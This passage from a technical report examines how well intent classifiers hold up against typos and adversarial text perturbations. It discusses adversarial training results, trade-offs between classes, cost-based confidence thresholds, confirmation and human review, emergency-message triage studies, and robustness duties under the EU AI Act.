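Each domain contains several intents, and without the starting accuracies, the changes do not show whether the gap between domains narrowed. The team also produced the altered test requests with the generator used for training and chose them to fool the original classifier. A new attack on the retrained classifier would probably find more errors. For MASSIVE, Le and colleagues report only an overall result, a gain of 25 points.

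Le and colleagues also trained on small shifts in the network's internal values, a method that is common for images and takes less computation, but it helped much less. It gained 10 points on the German data and nothing on MASSIVE. In the Books domain, accuracy on altered requests fell by 3 points.

Such training can still improve accuracy on unusual phrasings. In *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021) shift word embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. They then train on the original and shifted versions of each utterance, with a contrastive term that pulls the two encodings together and pushes other utterances away.

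Pan and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on three intent datasets. They also measured accuracy on a difficult subset of each test set, made up of the utterances least like their intent's training examples. Accuracy on these subsets rose from 91.1% to 92.1% for CLINC150, from 83.8% to 87.3% for BANKING77 and from 89.5% to 90.8% for HWU64. The largest gain was on BANKING77, which has many overlapping intents, and this fits the idea that the method widens narrow margins. However, all the results are averages over intents, and they did not test the classifier on typos, substitutions or any other attack.

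*Improving Robustness of Intent Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* clusters the encoded utterances of each intent more tightly and arranges the cluster centres to minimise the probability of misclassification. The paper reports significantly better robustness overall while retaining performance on normal text. Tighter clusters would also reduce the differences in spread that cause unequal errors in the two-class example. But if two intents share most of their wording, moving their centres apart will not help with requests that fit both.

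Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues defend against single-word changes by training on examples with substituted words. In half of each batch, they replace one word with the substitute they estimate, using gradients, will do the most damage. In some of the other examples, they substitute a random word or one that is much more common in another class. Averaged over four datasets, this lowered the attack success rate by 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for the smaller DistilBERT. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. The effect on attack success varied widely between datasets. For DistilBERT, the rate fell from 89.9% to 43.1% on news but stayed at about 73% on film reviews.

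These datasets have two to four broad classes. In intent classification, a substitution could change the correct intent without changing the training label, so a developer would need to keep words that distinguish one intent from another out of the substitutions.

Training with ordinary typing noise is simpler. Brom applied random typos, word swaps and other small changes to half of Laya's training utterances. On text with a mix of this noise, accuracy rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and 0.8 in English (0.1 to 1.5). Accuracy on clean text rose by 0.3 points in both languages, but both intervals include zero. In Portuguese, noise had reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 93.0%, and the new training raised it to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss.

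These figures are averages over all intents and three training runs. A gain of 1.6 points is 16 more correct answers per 1,000 messages, and all 16 could come from intents that were already strong. Brom reports results for the greedy typo search only for models trained without noise, so it is unclear whether noise training also helps against deliberate attacks.

### Changing the intents or their examples

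Merging two intents removes every error between them. In the invented bank example, replacing "cancel card" and "lost card" with a single "card problem" intent would make 192 of their 200 utterances count as correct without retraining, a robust recall of 96%. "Balance" would then be the weakest intent at 70%, because its errors would still go to the merged intent.

The software still has to find out whether the customer wants to cancel a card or report it lost. It can ask, ideally with buttons, since a typo can't change which button someone presses. When both intents lead to the same action, as with the two weather intents in Redwood, merging them has no downside. Accuracy on clean text was higher in Redwood after Larson and Leach merged or removed colliding intents, but no one has measured the effect under attack.

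Adding new phrasings to a weak intent teaches the classifier more ways to recognise it and increases its weight in the loss. Copying existing examples only increases the weight. In the earlier example of two classes with a ratio of ten to one, balancing the training data gives the rarer class more weight, which helps that class but raises the error rate of the more common one. If traffic keeps the old ratio, the share of all messages misclassified rises from 1.2% to 2.3%.

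New phrasings can largely avoid this drawback, as the extra out-of-scope examples did in the CLINC150 experiments. A more efficient training method may also partly make up for a shortage of examples. Pan and colleagues' contrastive method averaged 94.5% on the three full test sets using half of the training utterances per intent, while standard training averaged 94.6% using all of them.

### What the other classes pay

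Sun, Xu and colleagues object that Fair Robust Learning helps weak classes by making strong ones worse, and the CIFAR-10 results partly support them. With weights alone, average accuracy under attack fell by 1.2 points, or 12 points summed over the ten classes. The class that had been weakest gained at least 9.4 points, so the other nine must have lost at least 2.4 points each on average. In the soft-label pilot, the two weakest classes gained 14.2 points between them, and the other eight lost less, about 1.5 points each.

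Protecting the weakest class does not always lower average accuracy. With both weights and attack strengths, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.7 points, although average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the combined method improved average and weakest-class accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 53.6% to 56.1% on average and from 26.3% to 36.0% for the weakest class. A model that can only shift the boundary between two classes must lower accuracy on one to raise it on the other, but a neural network can also learn features that separate the two classes better.

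When training gives extra weight to a weak intent, the intent most often confused with it is the most likely to lose accuracy. If extra weight on "cancel card" moves the decision boundary, "lost card" requests will be the first to be misclassified as "cancel card". Comparing the flip matrices from before and after training would reveal this loss even when average accuracy is unchanged.

The stopping rule can also let strong classes get worse. Fair Robust Learning limits how far each class may fall below the average, so a model can meet the limit by lowering the average instead of improving its weak classes. Requiring a minimum robust recall for every intent, and limiting how much any intent may lose, would prevent this.

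## What unequal robustness means for deployment

Training rarely makes every intent equally robust, so an operator has to decide what the software may do with a prediction that could be wrong. This depends on how much harm each error would do and on whether the text was changed by accident or on purpose.

### Accidents and attacks

Ordinary typos hit every intent roughly in proportion to its traffic. If intent $i$ receives $n_i$ messages, typos make the classifier fail on a share $f_i$ of them, and each failure costs $c_i$, then

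$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_i n_i f_i c_i$$

The table applies this to an invented bank. One unit of cost is the cost of having a person read one message.

| Intent | Messages per 1,000 | Failures, ordinary typos | Cost of a failure | Expected cost per 1,000 messages | Failures, searched typo | Expected cost per attacked message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 800 | 4% | 1 | 32 | 50% | 0.5 |
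| Cancel card | 180 | 10% | 5 | 90 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Report stolen card | 20 | 6% | 200 | 240 | 25% | 50 |

"Cancel card" fails most often under ordinary typos, but reports of stolen cards account for two thirds of the expected cost.

An attacker chooses which messages to alter, so the calculation no longer depends on how much traffic each intent receives. Benz and colleagues warn that an attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class, which is dangerous if that class is also critical. In the table, "balance" is the most vulnerable of the three intents under a searched typo, but an attacker who wants to do damage would interfere with reports of stolen cards, the most robust intent.

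An attacker can often choose the wording as well as the typo. If each phrasing of an intent independently has a 5% chance of failing after some permitted typo, someone who tries 50 phrasings has a 92% chance of finding at least one that fails. A robust recall of 95% is therefore much less reassuring against a patient attacker than against accidental typos.

Many senders have no reason to perturb their text. A customer who wants to cancel a card can simply ask. Perturbation is useful to an attacker who can't get the result with a plain request, for example because a person also reads the text and would object to it, or because the attacker is interfering with someone else's message. A tester should therefore write down who could alter the text and what they would gain before choosing which intents to attack.

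### Missing an intent and triggering it

For a critical intent such as an emergency, the classifier can miss a real case or label an ordinary message as one. Robust recall measures only the misses. False triggers come from messages with any other intent, and common intents can produce many of them even at a low error rate.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages report an emergency. If noise makes the classifier miss 10% of the emergencies and label 1% of the other messages as emergencies, it misses 2 emergencies and raises about 10 false alarms, which are about a third of its 28 alarms. A missed emergency leaves someone without help, while a false alarm may occupy a responder whom another caller needs. The single cost $c_i$ in the formula above should therefore become a cost $c_{ij}$ for each pair of correct and predicted intents, multiplied by the corresponding cell of the flip matrix.

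It also helps to separate errors caused by noise from those the system makes without it. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software for documenting clinical conversations, ranks triage labels by urgency and counts the new cases of under-triage that appear when noise is added to a dialogue. An operator could count new cases of over-triage in the same way.

### Spoken drone commands

Ameri and colleagues' study of voice commands for drones reports both overall accuracy and a measure of dangerous errors. A random grammar generated the commands, and synthetic voices with 11 regional accents read them. Each recording went through the system once clean and once with background noise. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed the recording, and a language model had to identify both the intent and the drone or team meant to carry out the command.

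The researchers injected two further faults. They removed the drone or team name from commands with 15% probability, and turned harmless commands into critical ones with 5% probability, for example by changing "report" to "abort".

The language model was tested with and without instructions to correct words by their sound. With these instructions, for example, it reads "drone tree" as "drone three".

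| | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct intent | 76.0% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Correct intent and target | 42.5% | 62.9% | 50.6% | 70.5% |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 0.414 | 0.153 | 0.320 | 0.074 |

The catastrophic failure rate is the proportion of "erroneously executed critical commands", such as an unintended abort or landing. The definition doesn't state the denominator, which is probably critical commands rather than all commands. Phonetic correction reduced the rate by 63% in noisy audio and 77% in clean audio but improved intent accuracy by only 7 to 9 points, so average accuracy would have greatly understated the benefit.

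The large gap between "zoom" and "altitude" remained even with correction. Ameri and colleagues attribute it to how distinctive the words sound. The recogniser once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person", and a similar error seems unlikely with "altitude". Noise lowered accuracy on every intent, and "survey" also lost more than most.

A missed "zoom" probably does little harm, because the operator can repeat it. Confusing "abort" with "suspend" is more serious, because "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, whereas "suspend" makes it hover in place. Operators may say "halt" or "stop what you are doing", which could mean either, so the language model can choose the wrong intent even when the transcript is perfect. Ameri and colleagues recommend putting exact definitions and examples in the prompt. Agreeing on fixed words with the operators would address the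 ambiguity in the commands themselves.

The proposed interface has several safeguards:

- It rejects commands that the drone can't carry out in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground.
- It asks the operator to repeat a command if confidence is below a lower threshold, and to confirm it if confidence lies between that threshold and a higher one.
- It lowers the confidence by at least 0.1 if the language model had to correct the transcript.
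- It requires confirmation for critical commands such as "abort", however high the confidence.

The study included no human operators, so its failure rates do not show how many errors confirmation would catch. The absolute rates are also hard to transfer to a real system because the faults were injected. All the speech was synthetic and the noise was random, so the study covers accidental errors but not attacks by someone searching for sounds that trigger a particular command.

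### An acceptance threshold from costs

The point at which software should stop and ask follows from two costs. Let $C_e$ be the cost of a wrong action, $C_r$ the cost of deferring to a person, and $p$ the probability that the predicted intent is correct. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, and deferring costs $C_r$. Acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

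If a wrong action costs as much as 10 reviews, the acceptance threshold is 0.90. At 100 reviews it is 0.99.

Brom, who derives the same rule, proves that it minimises expected cost if the confidence is calibrated, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. In his measurements, the savings depended heavily on calibration. On Portuguese requests at a cost ratio of 10, the rule cost 0.248 reviews per message with Jev, compared with 1 for sending every message to a person. With Laya as released, which was overconfident, it cost 0.99, so automation saved almost nothing. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples, reduced this to 0.79.

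At a ratio of 100, the released Laya cost 3.04 reviews per message before scaling and 1.28 after it. Even after scaling, it cost more than having a person decide every message.

For very costly actions, a high enough threshold may not exist. Because of Jev's rounding, an answer at 1.00 can have any probability from 0.995 upwards. Of 728 Portuguese answers at 1.00, 4 were wrong. At that error rate, checking even these answers is cheaper once a wrong action costs more than about 180 reviews. (Brom's 95% interval for the error rate puts the break-even point anywhere from about 70 to 670.)

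Deferral also does more harm for some intents than for others. Confirming a card cancellation delays a customer by a few seconds, but the same delay may injure someone if a drone is flying towards them. If deferring "abort" is half as harmful as a wrong abort, the threshold falls to 0.5, and if it is more harmful, the drone should obey at once. Requiring confirmation for every critical command is therefore hard to defend for commands meant to stop something. One compromise is to take a reversible step immediately. If hovering is safe, the drone could hover as soon as the system detects a possible "abort" and wait for confirmation before it lands.

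### Thresholds chosen on clean text

Many operators set a target, such as 95% accuracy among the decisions the software makes alone, and look for a threshold that meets it on labelled examples. The simplest method picks the lowest threshold at which measured accuracy reaches the target. This method missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations where the calibration and test texts came from the same source. The failures come from sampling error, because the lowest threshold that meets the target on the labelled examples often does so by luck.

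Learn then Test, a more cautious method, starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test supports the target. Its guarantee held in all 190 evaluations, but it made fewer automatic decisions. For Jev in Portuguese with a target of 99%, it accepted an average of 338 of 1,000 messages, compared with 848 for the simple method.

Caution about sampling error does not help when the text itself changes. Brom chose thresholds on 1,000 samples of clean text and applied them to text with typos in 10% of the words, swapped words and missing punctuation and accents. These are the results for a more cautious rule and a target of 95%:

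| | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy on noisy text | Promise broken on clean text | Promise broken on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The guarantee failed in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and typing noise for the fine-tuned Laya and in 9 for Jev. Learn then Test did no better.

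The fine-tuned Laya failed because it was so accurate on clean text. It could accept almost every message and still exceed the 95% accuracy target, so the calibration chose a very low threshold. When noise lowered overall accuracy to 93.9%, that threshold rejected too few messages to compensate. Jev in Portuguese barely met the target on clean text, so its calibration probably chose stricter thresholds that left more room for noise.

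Even a small change in the requests can break a statistical guarantee. On other clean requests from MASSIVE, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy was one point lower than on the main sample, and a 99% guarantee from Learn then Test failed in 30% of the trials. Brom advises calibrating on examples that resemble the traffic, including its noise. This covers accidental errors but not typos found by adversarial search.

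Like average accuracy, an overall promise can also hide a rare intent that the classifier nearly always gets wrong.

### One threshold per intent

The obvious remedy is to give each intent its own threshold, because error rates and the consequences of errors differ between intents. Brom tried this with 1,000 calibration requests spread across 59 predicted intents, or about 17 per threshold. The simple method missed the 99% target in 34% to 85% of trials, and the cautious method accepted no requests for any intent.

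Neither outcome reflects badly on the classifiers. For each intent, the cautious method needs at least 298 accepted requests without an error to support a guarantee of 99% accuracy, or 58 for 95%. Across 59 intents, that is about 17,600 or 3,400 labelled requests, all classified correctly. An operator with fewer labelled requests could set one threshold for a small group of intents where errors are most serious and another for the rest, and collect most of the new labels for the first group.

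A confidence threshold set for one intent applies only when the classifier predicts that intent, so it limits false triggers but not misses. Raising the threshold for "emergency" sends more predicted emergencies to a person before anyone acts. A real emergency that the classifier labels "opening hours" is checked only against the threshold for "opening hours".

To catch misses, the system has to look at the probability of the critical intent even when another intent scores higher. If missing an emergency costs $C_m$, a person should read the message whenever

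$$p_{\text{emergency}} > \frac{C_r}{C_m}$$

If missing one emergency is as bad as doing 200 reviews, the limit is a probability of 0.5%. Jev's rounding would hide any probability below that, so a lower limit would be useless with Jev. The rule also needs low probabilities to be calibrated, though there are few examples to check them against, and it fails if a typo removes nearly all the evidence for the emergency.

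### Confidence before and after an attack

A deployed system receives only the attacked version of a message, so its acceptance threshold applies to the confidence after the attack. For decisions changed by typos, Brom reports a median confidence of 0.9999 before the attack, which does not show that the wrong answers would pass the threshold.

Brom gives the confidence after the attack for three examples, the first two of which are already familiar:

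| Clean request | Wrong intent after typos | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open temperature" | play music | 0.9993 | 0.33 |
| A request for a groomer who takes only cats | play game | 0.9993 | 0.92 |
| "eliminar uma lista" (delete a list) | turn up the lights | 0.99997 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.95 would have sent all three examples to a person, while at 0.85 the software would have acted on two of them. Three examples are too few to show how often a threshold stops an attack, and Brom does not report what share of all successful attacks would pass one.

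The search also stopped as soon as the decision changed, but an attacker who knows about the acceptance threshold could keep adding typos until the wrong intent passes it. A realistic test would therefore continue the search until the wrong intent passes the threshold or the budget runs out, and count only the first outcome as a successful attack. Attacks that change the decision without passing the threshold still do harm by adding messages to the review queue.

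### Confirmation and second checks

Confirmation works well against false triggers. If the software asks "Do you want to cancel your card?", a customer who asked for their balance can say no. Confirmation helps with misses only when the question reveals the mistake. Someone who reported an emergency will probably object if asked to confirm a request for opening hours, but the software may give the hours without asking.

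An interface that hardly ever makes a dangerous error but constantly interrupts the operator is unusable, so Ameri and colleagues measure how often their system asks for clarification. People who see the same question many times a day may also start to agree without reading it. It makes sense to ask for confirmation only before actions that have serious consequences and are hard to undo, and to name the action in full so that operators don't mistake "abort" for "suspend".

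A second classifier can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the system combines the two. Suppose each one misses 20% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of other messages, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 20% | 1% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 36% | 0.01% |
| Alarm if either one detects an emergency | 4% | 2% |

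Requiring two classifiers to agree suits an intent like "cancel card", where a false trigger is the main worry. For emergencies, detection by either classifier should be enough to raise an alarm.

Two classifiers that share an encoder or training data will often fail on the same messages. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the share of emergencies that both miss from 4% to 12%. A check that does not use the text is more independent. The drone interface's rule against impossible commands is one example, and a bank could check whether the customer has an active card before cancelling one. Typos cannot change the facts these checks rely on, but the checks catch only errors that contradict those facts.

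### Human review and monitoring

The number of human reviews needed to avoid one more error depends on how many messages people already review. In Brom's Portuguese data, sending the least confident 10% to a person removed 32 of Jev's 53 errors, at about 3 reviews per avoided error. The next 10% took about 6 reviews per avoided error. For the fine-tuned Laya, the number rose from about 5 to about 25. Below 80% automation, almost no errors remained. These figures are for clean text, and noise would change them because it adds errors and lowers the confidence of some correct answers.

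Deferred messages also share the same reviewers, so if noise triples the number of deferred messages, an emergency in the queue waits longer. Ordering the queue by the probability of a critical intent would reduce that delay, unless the attack or the noise has removed the signs of urgency.

Once the system is running, someone has to check the decisions it makes alone. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which people labelled every deferred request and a random 5% of the accepted ones, which gave about 25 audited requests in each window of 500. A monitor that retrained the classifier when these audits suggested that a guarantee no longer held usually reacted late. Its median first retraining came 1,924 requests after new topics appeared, and 2,792 after some intents swapped labels.

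Choosing the threshold again in every window worked better when noise came and went. In a stream where the share of requests with typing errors rose and fell in a regular cycle, accuracy among accepted requests fell below 95% in 0.7% of windows with this method, compared with 51% with a method that re-estimated the accuracy at each level of confidence. However, choosing the threshold again required people to label about a third of all requests.

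None of these experiments monitored individual intents, which requires even more labels. With 60 intents, 25 audits per window average less than one per intent. If 12 of the 20 emergency messages in the report's opening example were classified as other intents and the software acted on all 12, a random 5% audit would have only a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

False triggers of a rare intent are easier to monitor than misses, because people can check every message that receives the rare label, while misses are scattered among thousands of ordinary messages. An operator can look for misses where they are most likely, such as among customers who repeat a request within minutes or call after using the chat. A smaller random audit is still necessary, because this search won't find customers who gave up.

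### Emergency calls and crisis messages

Research on emergency messages shows large differences between classes even without added noise. In *SeaAlert*, Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) classified maritime radio messages as distress, urgency, safety or routine. They used a language model to generate 1,872 messages, converted them to speech, added radio noise and transcribed the result. At the higher noise level, the transcripts had a word error rate of 36%.

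They compared RoBERTa with a simpler classifier that looks only at which words a message contains. The table gives F1 scores on clean text and the drop after heavy noise:

| Class | RoBERTa, clean | Drop | Word-based classifier, clean | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Urgency | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Safety | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Routine | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

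The two classifiers performed almost equally well on clean text, with average F1 scores of 0.670 and 0.674. An operator comparing only those scores would not have known that noise would nearly destroy the word-based classifier's ability to recognise safety messages while hardly affecting its recognition of distress messages.

Fortunately, distress was the most robust class for both classifiers, but RoBERTa still missed 20% of distress messages on clean text, or about 14 of 70. It also recognised only 54% of urgency messages. Many of its errors on urgency and safety messages labelled them routine, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

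Atia and colleagues also wrote 15 deliberately difficult messages. Both classifiers misclassified all three messages about drills, which suggests that exercise traffic could set off a real response. Three messages are too few to estimate a rate, and all the main data are synthetic. The team calls for human review and for tests on real radio traffic.

Systems can also avoid missed emergencies by raising too many alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 786 wrong triage decisions, of which 763 were too urgent and only 23 not urgent enough. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more overall (rank correlation −0.73). Overstating urgency is probably the better error for a single crisis message, but in a crisis service with few staff, hundreds of unnecessary escalations could delay help for the people who need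 it most. The study's counts do not measure the effect of typos or other perturbations.

*TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed design for emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, treats low transcription confidence as a possible sign of distress. If a garbled transcript contains fragments that suggest urgency, the call moves up the queue and a dispatcher listens to it directly. The usual fallback is instead to prompt the person to try again. Trained dispatchers still make the triage decisions, but a bad line or an unfamiliar accent can also move a less serious call ahead of others.

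### Duties under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses. According to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the list covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" and systems that dispatch or prioritise emergency services.

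The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), still a draft in May 2026, gives examples of which systems are high-risk. These include software that assigns a level of urgency to calls to the European emergency number (112), a tool that only alerts a human call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside this category because it doesn't evaluate the call. This exclusion matters for robustness because many of the wrong intents in the drone study began as transcription errors.

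Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use them. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively.

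Article 15 sets no minimum figure and does not mention results for individual output classes. A provider that declared only overall accuracy could therefore leave poor performance on the emergency class undisclosed. Article 9 is more useful to regulators because it requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. For software that ranks emergency calls, an obvious metric is the share of urgent calls it misses under realistic noise.

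These duties do not apply yet. They were postponed by an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the late preparation of technical standards as one reason why the burden on companies is heavier than expected. Until those standards exist, providers must decide for themselves which perturbations, budgets and failure rates are appropriate for an emergency call.
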